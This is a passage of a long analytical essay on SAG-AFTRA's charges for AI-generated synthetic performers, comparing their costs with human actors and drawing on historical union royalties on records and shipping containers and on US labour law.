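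The union might also get more than scale. The ordinary charge refers to "scale use and holding fees", but the clause on breaking the ban refers only to what a human "would have been paid". If the advertiser had been negotiating with a well-known actor before it switched to a synthetic performer, the union could claim that actor's likely fee. This may be the most useful part of the clause for the union, though the union would need evidence of whom the advertiser had in mind.

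### Who receives the money

The memorandum requires the advertiser to pay 1.5 session fees, but the sentence containing that requirement doesn't name a recipient. SAG-AFTRA's summary describes the whole amount as a contribution to the benefit funds. According to the joint answers, the fees go to the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan and the pension plan, or to the AFTRA Retirement Fund for audio commercials. The memorandum fits this reading, because it requires the plans to report to the union the amount they received. Davis+Gilbert's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, likewise divides the new AI payments between individual performers and the pension and health fund.

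Almost all the money goes to the health and pension plans. The contribution rate is 23.5%, of which 22.35 points normally go to the plans and 1.15 to three smaller funds for the industry and for administration. If the same split applies to synthetic performers, about $130 of the $3,934 goes to those smaller funds.

No actor receives the money directly. The principal who appears beside the synthetic performer earns only the usual fees. The actor who might have had the part receives nothing, and neither do the people whose faces and performances went into the training data. Members benefit indirectly if the money helps to keep the health plan solvent. But a payment for a character that nobody played doesn't count towards any actor's eligibility for health cover, so the charge could strengthen the plan while fewer members qualify for it.

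TheWrap suggested that payments for synthetic performers might go into a fund for members generally, like the shared part of the streaming bonus, but the advertising contract doesn't distribute money this way.

### Synthetic voices on records and generated characters in games

The other precedent Crabtree-Ireland cited was the union's agreement with record labels. According to TheWrap, labels must pay the same streaming royalties for a synthetic voice track as for a human one, so they can't avoid royalties by generating the vocals. If the rule works that way, it comes much closer to cost parity than the advertising rule. Royalties rise with the number of streams, so a label that replaced the singer on a hit would keep paying for as long as the song was popular. The advertising charge also increases with use, but by less than a quarter of what a human would have earned.

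TheWrap's version calls for some caution because the same article described the advertising charge as equal to an actor's pay. The article also does not explain who collects the royalty when no singer has earned it. If it goes to a collective fund, the rule resembles the one for advertisements. If it goes to other artists on the recording, they would gain from the use of a synthetic performer, which no actor does under the Commercials Contract.

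Video games fall under a different contract, the Interactive Media Agreement. SAG-AFTRA's members ratified it in July 2025, after a long dispute in which AI was a central issue, and it runs until October 2028. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide to the full text by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes detailed rules for digital replicas but mentions no charge for a character that a developer generates without drawing on an identifiable performer.

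The agreement covers a voice replica if the developer made it to produce new dialogue and based it primarily on an actor's union work. The developer then pays for each line the replica generates, with a line defined as roughly ten words. Replicas that a developer makes from non-union material, or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name, fall into a separate category but usually require consent and bargaining too. Consent must specify whether the developer will use the replica for "real-time generation", in which the character answers the player with unscripted speech.

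A developer who asks a voice generator for "a tired detective in his fifties" without naming an actor seems to fall outside these rules. This gap matters more in games than in advertising, because games can contain thousands of lines for minor characters whose voices players don't expect to recognise. The union did obtain a reporting requirement in games that it lacks in advertising. Within 90 days of a game's release, the developer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the actor's pay.

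### The first year in use

In advertising, the union learns of a synthetic performer after the fact. The advertiser pays the plans within 30 days of the first airing, and the plans then tell the union the role, the commercial and the amount. If the advertiser doesn't pay, the union gets no report. Unless someone on the production complains, the union would have to notice the character on screen and work out that nobody had played it.

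Companies began building systems for these payments about a year after the rule took effect. Advanced Television (2026) reported on 23 April that XR had extended its payment platform to digital replicas and synthetic performers. The system labels each kind of performer in the production data and tracks payments through estimates, cast lists and holding fees. Graham McKenna, XR's chief marketing officer, told StreamTV Insider that the union contract had been a major catalyst for the product. XR expects auditors to ask clients for every pension payment on every version of a commercial, and there could be thousands of versions once AI makes them cheap to produce.

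StreamTV Insider also describes the system as paying the plans what a human would have earned, though this may just be loose wording. If XR's software did calculate the charge that way, its clients would be paying about two and a half times what the joint answers require for a one-year streaming commercial.

XR also found in a survey that 22% of respondents used synthetic talent and 26% used digital replicas. Full-service agencies were the most frequent users of synthetic performers, at 31%. These figures suggest that the rule already applies to some commercials, though XR sells services to this market and its percentages don't separate union commercials from the many that no union contract covers.

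Lawyers and practitioners who met in Chicago in July 2026 were still working out how to distinguish a digital replica from an established digital technique, and how the terms apply across territories, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026). Many hadn't yet used the standard form for obtaining an actor's consent to a replica. Clients were also worried about the public relations risk of AI performers, a deterrent separate from the union's charge.

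Neither Loeb & Loeb nor StreamTV Insider mentions a payment for a synthetic performer, an amount negotiated for an all-synthetic commercial, or an arbitration over the ban on economic motives. The reason is unclear. Advertisers may be complying unnoticed, since the plans' reports to the union aren't public, or they may be making their synthetic commercials outside the contract. The union therefore went into the studio talks with a written rule but no public evidence that it had changed anyone's casting. The participants in Chicago were already discussing whether the studios' newer test of "significant additional value" might be included in the next Commercials Contract. The current one runs until 31 March 2028.

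## Would equal cost keep human actors employed?

The advertising charge falls short of parity in all but the smallest campaigns, so it reveals little about what producers would do if a synthetic performer really cost as much as a person. The union's prediction that they would hire the person depends on an argument that The A.V. Club sketched in January 2026. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

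1. Producers turn to synthetic performers mainly to save money.
2. A fee can remove the saving.
3. When a human and a synthetic performer cost the same, producers prefer the human.
4. A fee therefore keeps roles for human actors.

The conclusion that human actors would stay employed follows only if the fee cancels everything the producer saves by using an AI performer. Equal cost could mean matching the actor's pay or everything a producer spends to get an actor on film, which can be many times as much.

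### What AI film-makers save

Companies that make AI films sell them largely on price. Particle6, the company behind Tilly Norwood, has claimed to cut costs by up to 90%, according to Resident's *Particle6* (2025). Van der Velden told Priestley "about half the time, half the cost". A production that would otherwise cost $10 million would cost as little as $1 million by the first figure and about $5 million by the second. Both figures come from the seller, but half is probably the better guide, because Van der Velden offered it as what the company usually tells people, whereas "up to 90%" describes its best case.

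Some claimed savings are larger. Al Bayan's *فيلم يحقق 78.5 مليون دولار وفورات تكلفة* (2026) describes a two-hour fantasy film made for $1.5 million, when a film of that kind would normally need $80 million. That is a saving of 98%, but only if somebody would have financed the $80 million version. Kim Kwang-jip, who runs the Korean AI company Studio Meta-K, also claimed a saving of about 98% in November 2025. Asia Business Daily reported his example of a project that once took eight months and $1.5 million and now took two weeks and $30,000.

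A year later Kim was more cautious. At an industry event in Taipei he put the cost of AI generation alone at up to 500 million won, about $366,000, for a 100-minute film, according to Film Pro's *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы*. He added that AI companies were selling at a loss to win customers. If they raised prices tenfold, generation would cost $3.66 million, as much as the whole budget of an average Asian film. That increase would help close the cost gap between AI and human actors on cheap films, as the union wants, but it would barely affect the comparison with an $80 million film.

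Much of the saving has little to do with actors' pay. When Van der Velden explained to Priestley why AI productions have a smaller carbon footprint, she listed flights, catering and generators on set, all of which producers also pay for. Financial News (2025) cites an estimate that a film can cut its costs by 30% to 50% by using AI for visual effects while human actors still do the core acting. Particle6's best case is a 90% saving, which leaves 40 to 60 percentage points for everything else, including crew, sets, travel and cast. This comparison is rough, because the two estimates come from different people and may not describe similar films. Even so, a producer can save a good deal with AI while keeping every actor.

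Saving money is a plausible motive for using AI, and Film Pro's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ* reports that producers now discuss their savings in public. But the union's argument depends on the narrower claim that a charge on AI performers can cancel a saving spread across the whole production.

### A day performer at scale

Suppose a film needs an actor for one day to shoot a single scene in another city. The minimum is $1,283 under AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026), and the producer adds 22% in benefit contributions, the rate SAGindie gives for principal performers since September 2026. The travel line includes the contract's $75 daily meal allowance. The other figures below are assumptions for a modest production, and a real budget could differ considerably.

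| | Actor on location | Actor on a small stage, setting generated | Everything generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's pay | $1,283 | $1,283 | None |
| Benefit contributions | $282 | $282 | None |
| Travel, hotel and meals | $1,275 | None | None |
| Set, crew, wardrobe and equipment | $12,500 | $2,000 | None |
| Allowance for reshoots | $1,500 | None | None |
| AI generation and artists' time | None | $4,000 | $4,000 |
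| **Total** | **$16,840** | **$7,565** | **$4,000** |

Pay and contributions make up only 9% of the cost of the location shoot. If the producer generates everything and pays a fee equal to the actor's pay, the scene costs $5,283, less than a third of the cost on location. Adding the contributions to the fee raises the total to $5,565. For the generated scene to cost as much as the location shoot, the fee would have to be $12,840, ten times the actor's pay for the day.

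The producer can also generate the setting but film the actor on a small stage. Compared with that, dropping the actor saves $3,565. A fee equal to the actor's pay and contributions would still leave a saving of $2,000, but any fee above $3,565 would make it cheaper to hire the actor. A fee between $3,565 and $12,840 would save the actor's job without bringing back the location shoot, so most of the crew would still lose the work. SAG-AFTRA could count that as a success because it represents performers, but the unions that represent drivers, carpenters and camera crews might not.

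The example leaves out residuals, which would make the human actor cost more if the film did well. It also assumes that AI can generate the whole scene. If the producer has to film other actors there anyway, replacing one actor saves only $2,840 in pay, contributions and travel. Creating a character and fitting it into live footage could easily cost more than that, and the producer would then hire the human even if there were no fee on AI performers.

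### Stars and extras

If a producer replaces a star with an AI performer but still shoots the film, nearly all the saving is the star's pay. For a lead who earns $5 million for ten weeks, a fee of $5 million would therefore come close to equalising the cost. A fee set at scale would be ten times the weekly minimum of $4,456, or $44,560, which is less than 1% of the saving.

Charging the full $5 million would be difficult because the producer never negotiated with a star for the role. The producer could claim it would have cast an unknown at scale, and the union would have no contract to disprove this. But stars may need the protection least. The Ankler's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?* argues that AI actors will probably be the use of AI that viewers find hardest to accept, because viewers form one-sided attachments to people like Julia Roberts and Tom Hanks. A studio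 that replaces a star therefore loses the following that the star's salary was paying for.

A fee equal to a human actor's pay and contributions would come closer to real parity for extras than for day performers, because pay is a larger share of what an extra costs. A background actor earns at least $231 a day, or $281 with contributions at 21.5%, so a hundred of them cost about $28,000 before costumes and meals. Once a producer has generated a crowd, adding another figure costs very little, but a fee of $281 per figure would cancel the saving on pay. Michigan Public reported in 2025 that background and voice actors were probably more vulnerable to replacement than famous ones.

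### What viewers say they want

If the costs were equal, producers might still choose humans because viewers prefer them. Surveys strongly support the union on this point. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) polled 1,106 US adults in early October 2025 and found that 65% thought it unacceptable for an AI character to play a role that a human would normally play, while 18% thought it acceptable. Respondents were more accepting of other uses, with 61% approving of AI for visual effects.

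YouGov also asked how an AI-generated character would affect people's interest in watching a live-action film. Of those polled, 53% said they would be less interested, 26% said it would make no difference and 6% said they would be more interested. Respondents aged 30 to 44 were the least put off, with 44% less interested and 12% more interested. The poll took place days after the row over Norwood began, which may have made some answers more negative.

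Later surveys support this. In a National Research Group survey reported by TheWrap, 56% of people said AI actors would never be as good as humans, and 7% said they already were. Hub Entertainment Research (2025) found discomfort with AI-generated actors even among the people most comfortable with AI in general. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,012 British adults about AI actors in advertisements, and 69% said they had seen them. Of those who had seen such advertisements online, 76% disliked the AI actors and 68% found them less convincing than humans.

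In the British results, 44% accepted AI actors as background characters, compared with 23% for product demonstrations and 6% for health claims. Viewers are therefore less likely to object to AI taking the jobs of extras, which are among the easiest to replace.

People's answers to pollsters may not predict what they pay to see. *Late Night with the Devil*, a 2024 horror film, briefly showed three AI-generated images, and campaigners called for a boycott. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the film still broke opening-weekend records for its distributor, and concludes that most of the public did not care. This is useful evidence about online outrage, but weak evidence about how audiences would respond to AI performers, because the images were decorative and human actors played all the parts people had come to see.

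For a large film, losing even a small share of viewers could outweigh the saving. If a studio expects to earn $100 million, losing about one in 7,800 paying viewers because of the synthetic character would cancel the $12,840 it saves on the day performer. A cautious studio might hire the human for that reason alone, although viewers can only stay away because of a synthetic performer if they know about it.

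### Whether viewers can tell

The doubts AI specialists expressed to TheWrap about the technology in early 2026 are out of date for short shots. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell real footage from matching clips made with seven recent video models. Each clip was five seconds long, had no sound and showed one person speaking. Viewers identified 52.6% of the AI clips as fake, barely better than chance, and 76% of the real clips as real. They had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two earlier collections of faked videos.

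People seem to overrate their ability to spot AI characters. In YouGov's American poll, 41% of respondents, and 61% of those under 30, expected to be able to spot one in a film.

A convincing five seconds is enough for a passer-by or a face in a crowd. A leading role also needs a voice, timing with other actors, and a character who stays consistent for two hours, and Shykula and colleagues tested none of those. In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*, Seitz (2026) reported at the end of September that several people who make AI films still found the work very difficult, though they also thought studios could not ignore AI filmmaking. That difficulty is also why Van der Velden often acts Norwood's scenes herself.

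People respond differently to something when they know or suspect that AI made it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes an experiment in which people saw or heard identical video art and music, and reported stronger emotion when they believed the artist was human. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people and found that their gaze depended more on whether they thought a video was real than on whether it was. Viewers who know AI might be involved could start looking for mistakes. The videos in the study showed physical scenes rather than acting, but a film with a famous synthetic lead would seem to invite similar scrutiny.

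Audiences' preference for humans therefore protects leading actors much better than minor ones. A studio can hardly hide that its star is synthetic, because stars are expected to give interviews and attend premieres, but it can hide that a waiter who appears for four seconds is. Disclosure rules would narrow that difference. YouGov found that 94% of Britons wanted companies to disclose AI actors in advertisements, and noted that New York had recently made such disclosure compulsory. Without disclosure, or a credible threat of it, a producer choosing between a human and a synthetic waiter at the same price has little reason to worry about the audience's reaction.

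### What producers have done so far

Since July 2025, Norwood has appeared mainly in a comic short, monologues on social media and a music video, which is a short record for such a famous character. In *SAG-AFTRA extends contract negotiations as WGA finalizes demands* (March 2026), Davies reported that Xicoia had announced a wider universe of AI actors called the "Tillyverse". Van der Velden had told TheWrap that Hollywood directors were experimenting with Norwood and that some results would appear within months.

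Particle6, the company that made Norwood, began developing the first feature, *Misaligned*, in July 2026. Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026) describes it as a hybrid production. Particle6 planned to recruit directors, writers and editors from the wider industry and train them to work with AI, and had already retrained more than 30 of its own staff. IBC quoted the company as saying that AI could support such a film "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement, and time".

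Using Norwood for the first time is not especially cheap, because Van der Velden's team spent months on the character's appearance and then more months on its personality and backstory. Those costs don't recur, so each further role lowers the average cost per role, which gives the owner a reason to cast the character in as many productions as possible. A fee on every role would add up as the character was used more, whereas a single payment for creating it would soon be spread over too many roles to matter.

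Other film-makers have mostly used AI for work other than acting. A Google Cloud customer story about a Korean production has a section headed "Replacing CGI, not performances", though Google sells the tools and has an interest in making them sound harmless. Netflix agreed to spend up to $600 million on InterPositive, Ben Affleck's start-up, whose software handles editing, lighting and background changes. Synthetic performers are more common in advertising, where roles are shorter.

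This pattern fits the union's claim that producers prefer humans. It is stronger than the claim requires, because producers hired people for most parts during those months even though no fee applied to synthetic performers in films. But they may have done so because the technology was awkward, because they feared bad publicity or because they were negotiating with the union. The technology is improving and the negotiations are over, so their choices in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of how they would behave later.

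### Reasons to pay the same for a synthetic performer

Some producers would want a synthetic performer even if it saved them no money. An analysis published by Duke University in May 2026 lists several risks a studio avoids by using one: human actors can get injured or fall out with the crew, which can delay filming, and a scandal can hurt a finished film. Producers might reasonably pay extra to avoid these risks, as they do for insurance.

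Synthetic performers also appeal to producers because they can be controlled. "I'm in control of what Tilly does," Van der Velden told FEED (2026). A synthetic performer will not object to a scene, ask for a rewrite or sign with a rival studio. Actors can refuse dangerous work, and a producer may want a character to do something no responsible stunt coordinator would allow. If danger is the only concern, a digital replica of a consenting actor works just as well, and the actor gets paid. The 2026 contract reflects this by requiring a producer to show what a synthetic performer adds compared with a replica, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

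A fee based on actors' pay would also leave out the value of speed. If AI does halve production time, the producer can release the film sooner and pay less interest on its loans. The producer can also change a scene months later without checking whether an actor is available.

A synthetic lead may put viewers off, but it also gets a small film noticed. *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’* (Stein, 2026) covered the project the day it was announced, long before there was anything to watch. *Misaligned* is about an AI character, so replacing Norwood with a human would remove the reason most people have heard of it.

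A fee would probably have the least effect on companies' desire to own a character. Van der Velden told Priestley that Norwood was "my Mickey Mouse" and that she was building "the next Disney". A company that owns a popular character can license it for films, advertisements and merchandise without sharing the income with a performer. It would compare the fee mainly with the value of all that future business, not with one actor's pay for one film. Crabtree-Ireland's prediction that producers will "choose a human every time" is hard to believe of a company that sells synthetic performers, but much more plausible of an ordinary film-maker who needs someone to play a detective.

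### Whether a fee would mean fewer films

The fee raises the cost of films that use synthetic performers, but not of films with an entirely human cast. An obvious objection is that producers respond to higher costs by making fewer films. A producer who had planned to use synthetic performers could hire humans instead. The producer could also pay the fee, cut the characters from the script, abandon the film, or make it through a company that has no union contract, and none of these options gives an actor a job.

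The fee would take up the largest share of the budget on very cheap productions. Financial News reports that Staircase Studio AI planned to make 30 films in four years for under $500,000 each. If a $500,000 film had ten synthetic characters, each on screen for the equivalent of ten days' work, the fee at the standard day rate would be $128,300, about a quarter of the budget. At the union's "moderate low budget" rate of $449 a day, it would be $44,900, or 9%. If the union wanted to keep small films viable, it could scale the fee as it already scales actors' pay.

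Defenders of AI film-making also argue that lower costs will create work. Kwon Han-sl, the founder of the Korean company Studio Freewillusion, told The Korea Times (2025) that if 10 people can make what once took 20, the industry can make two productions instead of one. Van der Velden expects output to triple, according to the headline of Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*. This could be true for crews and AI artists if audiences have the time and money to watch that much more. Actors gain only if the extra productions hire them. If output tripled and each production used a third as many actors, total employment for actors would stay the same, but if all the casts were wholly synthetic, it would fall to zero.

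The objection is strongest for films that would not otherwise exist. A director who can raise $1.5 million for a fantasy film was never going to spend $80 million, so the film's synthetic characters have not taken roles from anyone. Charging a fee for them would discourage the film without protecting any actor's job, and might put the human crew out of work. The objection is weaker for a studio that could easily afford a cast. Charging the fee only where a human would otherwise have played the role would solve the problem in principle, but someone would have to decide what the producer would have done without AI.

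### A union whose benefit plans earn from AI

The other objection is that the fee could give the union a conflict of interest. If the studios' fees went to the union's benefit plans, as the advertisers' payments do, the plans would receive money only when a synthetic performer took a role. A fee that worked perfectly would therefore raise nothing. If the plans came to depend on the income, the union would have a reason to want the fee low enough for producers to keep paying it.

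The day performer example shows how strong that temptation could be. If the producer plans to generate the setting either way, then at a fee of $3,600 it hires the actor, and the benefit plans receive $282 in contributions. At $3,500 it generates the character too, and the plans receive $3,500, more than twelve times as much. A negotiator thinking only of the plans' finances would choose the lower fee, and the actor would lose the part.

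The union also has reasons to protect members' jobs. Members elect its leaders and vote on its contracts, and most of them want parts more than they want a well-funded plan they might not qualify for. The union's dues also depend partly on what members earn. Without any fee, the plans would lose the $282 and get nothing in return. The conflict would become serious if synthetic performers grew common enough for the fees to pay a large share of members' health care, because cutting back the use of AI would then mean cutting benefits. Unions have collected charges on labour-saving technology before, so the problem is not new.

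### How economists would tax robots

Economists have studied a similar question for whole economies. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model an economy in which robots can replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. People choose an occupation when young, and older routine workers can no longer switch. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to tax robots until the existing routine workers retire. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning allow for more varied households and a government that can tax incomes but cannot individually compensate each person who loses from automation. They estimate the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

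Both models support a tax because it reduces inequality that income tax alone cannot fix, and both count the lost output as a cost. The union instead aims to preserve work in one occupation. Its fee would also be far larger. In the example of the day performer, a fee equal to the performer's pay adds 32% to the $4,000 cost of generating the scene, and a fee that raises the total to the cost of the location shoot adds 321%. These models don't justify a charge of that size, though they weren't designed to evaluate one. A government can also tax every firm and spend the revenue on anyone who needs it, whereas a union can charge only the companies that sign its contracts.

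The idea of a temporary tax applies fairly well to actors. Someone who has spent 25 years playing small parts may find it hard to start a new career, while a teenager can consider the state of the industry before choosing to become an actor. That would support a fee that protects today's members and then declines, but Crabtree-Ireland did not propose one.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that robots and routine workers are interchangeable in the tasks robots can do, so buyers have no reason to care which did the work. The union assumes the opposite about acting. If viewers do care, as they seem to with leading roles, a fee that leaves the synthetic performer somewhat cheaper might still be enough to keep a human in the part. But in a crowd scene, where viewers can't tell the difference, a producer facing equal costs has no particular reason to hire people, so the fee would have to make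 synthetic extras more expensive than human ones.

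## Earlier unions that charged for labour-saving technology

Two American unions won payments from employers for technology that did their members' work. Musicians secured a royalty on records in the 1940s, and dockworkers secured a charge on shipping containers in 1960 that carriers still pay. In both cases the money went into a collective fund, because nobody could tell which worker had lost work to a particular record or container. Such a charge can replace some lost wages and, if it is high enough, discourage use of the technology.

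### The musicians' royalty on records

Recorded sound put many musicians in cinemas and radio stations out of work during the 1920s and 1930s. Copyright law entitled composers, but not players, to payment for recordings of their work (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022). James Petrillo, who became president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) in 1940, was convinced that records had eliminated up to 60% of live music jobs (DownBeat, 2024). He demanded that record companies pay into a union fund, and on 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped recording.

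The companies had spent the previous three months stockpiling recordings. They also tried and failed to break the strike by recording in Cuba and Mexico. Radio stations ran short of new records and hired more live musicians, so the ban itself created work for a time. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in only in late 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's appeal to end the strike.

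Gignoux (1959), the federal judge who later reviewed the arrangement in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, put the royalty at about 1% of a record's suggested retail price. The Music Performance Trust Fund gives the rate as 2.5% of the companies' gross sales. Companies sell to shops for less than the retail price, so the two figures may be closer than they look. The royalty raised about $4.5 million, which the union divided among its 700 local branches according to membership. The branches paid musicians to give free public concerts.

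The union had sole control of this money, and in 1947 Congress outlawed such arrangements in the Taft-Hartley Act. The record companies stopped paying at the end of that year, and the musicians stopped recording again the next day. The second strike lasted almost a year, until the companies agreed to pay the royalty to an independent trustee, who would use it to hire musicians for free concerts. The companies had refused to consider the plan unless their own lawyers, the Justice Department and a leading Republican approved it. Senator Robert Taft, the Act's main author, approved it on the day he received the draft.

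The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum as trustee. He was a Philadelphia lawyer who had bargained against the AFM for radio stations. Petrillo replied that if Rosenbaum was "all right with youse guys", the union would accept him too. Rosenbaum had to pay union rates but could hire non-members. Union branches recommended most of the concerts, and by mid-1958 less than 2% of the money had gone to non-members.

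In its first ten years the trust received more than $23 million and paid out nearly $16 million of it, in 1.35 million payments for more than 147,000 performances. The average payment was about $12, so a great many musicians received an occasional fee, but hardly any could live on it. A critical history from within the union, Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016), adds that most recipients earned their living outside music. The musicians who made the records had given up more than three years of recording work but did not receive the royalties. Many members in the big cities suspected that Petrillo was using the fund to win re-election.

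The royalty doesn't seem to have slowed the spread of records, and at about 1% of the price it was unlikely to. The number of companies that signed the trust agreement rose from 1,668 for the 1948 version to 2,258 for the 1954 version. The fund has lasted, and in 2004, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*, it paid musicians $10 million for 11,000 performances. The Music Performance Trust Fund credits the two strikes with leading to the union's pension fund and to later funds that pay musicians for the reuse of their recordings.

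The closest parallel with synthetic performers is in training. A few musicians made the records that put many others out of work, and the recorded performances of some actors may similarly help a model replace others. The AFM deliberately directed the royalty to musicians who had lost work rather than to those on the recordings, which left the recording musicians with a grievance. But the companies owed the royalty only on records that AFM members had made, whereas a producer owes a charge on synthetic performers when no member plays the part. Petrillo could also halt all new recordings by withdrawing his members, while an actors' strike can stop only productions that still need actors.

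### The dockworkers' charge on containers

Dockworkers used to load cargo onto ships piece by piece. With containers, workers at a warehouse far from the port could fill a steel box that a crane then lifted aboard whole. In 1958 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, refused to handle containers that non-members had packed elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1972) reports that the New York employers agreed in principle to some compensation for regular dockworkers, but wanted unrestricted use of containers and control over the size of work gangs. The union proposed a royalty. After a strike by some 70,000 workers in 1959, the two sides agreed to let arbitrators set the amount if negotiations failed.

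The arbitrators announced their award in November 1960. The current agreement between the ILA and the employers' group United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the *Master Contract* (2024), still reprints it. The charge applied to containers that non-members had packed or unpacked away from the pier. It was 35 cents a ton on a conventional ship, 70 cents on a partly converted one, and $1 on a ship with more than two hatches, or more than 40% of its cargo space, fitted for containers. The rate therefore rose with the amount of work a ship was likely to take away. From October 1961, either side could ask to change the rate if containers had affected jobs more or less than expected.

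The parties have since added further charges. These are the standard rates from October 2024:

| Charge | Rate per ton | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | $1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Second royalty (1971) | $1.00 | Health care |
| Third royalty (1977) | $1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | Health care |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | Local health, holiday and vacation plans |
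| Freight station charge | $0.25 | Subsidies for container packing by members, and training |

At $5.60 a ton, the carrier pays $56 in royalties on a container holding ten tons of cargo. The top rate of the first royalty is still $1 a ton, although US prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1960. A fixed fee for synthetic performers would also lose value to inflation unless the contract tied it to actors' pay.

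The payments became substantial for those who kept their jobs. According to *Master Contract Negotiations 2012-2013*, a presentation by the head of USMX (Adam, 2013), dockworkers received $211 million in 2011, or about $15,500 each. A tenth of the total went to the international union for its expenses. The employers argued that the royalty had become an entitlement with no remaining justification, and tried to end or cap it in the 2012 talks. The union refused to discuss this for months, and the employers eventually settled for a cap of $211 million and half of any surplus. The contract signed in 2025 restored the full royalties to the union's side, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

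The charge did not save most of the jobs. *Port Dockworkers*, by Talley, reports that the number of US dockworkers fell 86%, from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986. At the Port of New York and New Jersey, the number fell 90%, from 35,000 in the 1950s to 3,500, according to Capital & Main. Containers were not the only cause, because from 1953 a public commission was also removing casual workers from New York's docks. Jobs might have disappeared faster without the royalty, but a charge of $1 a ton clearly didn't make carriers go back to loading by hand.

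The contract also encourages carriers to let ILA members pack the containers. Carriers receive a credit against the royalties if they use approved packing stations staffed by union members, and the stations receive a subsidy for every hour worked. USMX's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) records about 347,000 subsidised hours that year, out of 49 million hours worked by ILA members. After decades of royalties and 35 years of subsidies, these stations account for less than 1% of members' work.

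Other parts of the contracts probably did more for employment. In the 1960s New York employers cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 and in return guaranteed eligible dockworkers a year's pay, at first for 1,600 hours and later for 2,080. Levinson, a historian of container shipping, notes that a tax on containers was still funding this guaranteed income in 2005. The current contract bans fully automated terminals and bars employers from introducing new technology until they have agreed staffing levels or completed arbitration. Between 2014 and 2024 container tonnage at the ports grew by 42% and members' hours by 43%, so labour per ton hardly changed. The ban on automation explains this better than the container charge, which carriers had been paying since 1960.

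On the Pacific coast, a separate dockworkers' union gave up its restrictive work rules in 1960 in exchange for job security, better pensions and early retirement bonuses. The deal saved the industry about $200 million by 1966 and gave the workers about $29 million, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. More than a third of members voted against it, and younger workers were especially critical. The writer and dockworker Eric Hoffer said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, found a similar pattern among New York's dockworkers, printers and other trades, whose unions protected current members' jobs better than the next generation's. SAG-AFTRA's members might face the same choice between protecting themselves and protecting future actors, since a fee that supports today's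 health plan would do little for people who never get a first part.

The container royalty is closer than the record royalty to a charge on synthetic performers, because the employer pays when somebody or something outside the union does work that members used to do. It is much easier to administer, though, because anyone can weigh a container and find out who packed it, whereas there may never have been a human version of a synthetic performer's role. Cargo also has to pass through a port, where the ILA can refuse to work the ships of a carrier that hasn't signed. Even so, the parties had to lower the charge where carriers had alternatives. In 2015 they cut it from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton for Caribbean trade through several southern ports, because the full rate made it harder for carriers using ILA labour to compete.

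### Whether studios must bargain over a fee

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are known as mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful subjects, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) that neither may refuse to sign a contract because it leaves one out. If a fee for synthetic performers were not a mandatory subject, SAG-AFTRA could ask for it but could not lawfully strike to get it.

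Actors' pay and the contributions to their health and pension plans are plainly mandatory subjects of bargaining. An employer must also bargain over how a business decision affects its workers, even if it may make the decision alone. It is less clear whether an employer must bargain over the decision to use the technology. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964) the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers doing the same jobs. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an influential separate opinion that decisions to invest in labour-saving machinery, by contrast, belonged to management. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) the Court held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, but it expressly left the question of automation undecided.

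The union would argue that generating a character to play a part is like hiring a substitute actor, and that a fee paid into the actors' health plan concerns their benefits in any case. The studios could reply that deciding how to make a film is a creative and financial choice at the core of their business. The union's argument would be stronger if the fee supported the plans of actors the studios employ than if it went to a fund like the musicians' trust, which could pay people who had never worked for the companies. In a 1971 case about retired workers, the Supreme Court held that employers must bargain over benefits for people outside the bargaining unit only if those benefits "vitally" affect the employees inside it.

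The 2023 contract required the studios to bargain over individual synthetic performers regardless of what the statute required, but it didn't oblige them to accept a general fee.

### Bargaining to preserve members' work

A studio might get its synthetic performer from an outside AI company, which could object that the fee was designed to drive away its customers. Since 1959, federal law has banned most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop doing business with another company. The main defence is that the agreement preserves the work of the employer's own staff.

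The Supreme Court accepted this defence in *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967). Carpenters in Philadelphia refused to hang doors that a factory had already cut and fitted, as their contract allowed. The door manufacturers complained of an illegal boycott. The Court ruled for the carpenters because they wanted to keep work they had traditionally done for their own employer. The refusal would have been illegal if their real aim had been to put pressure on another company.

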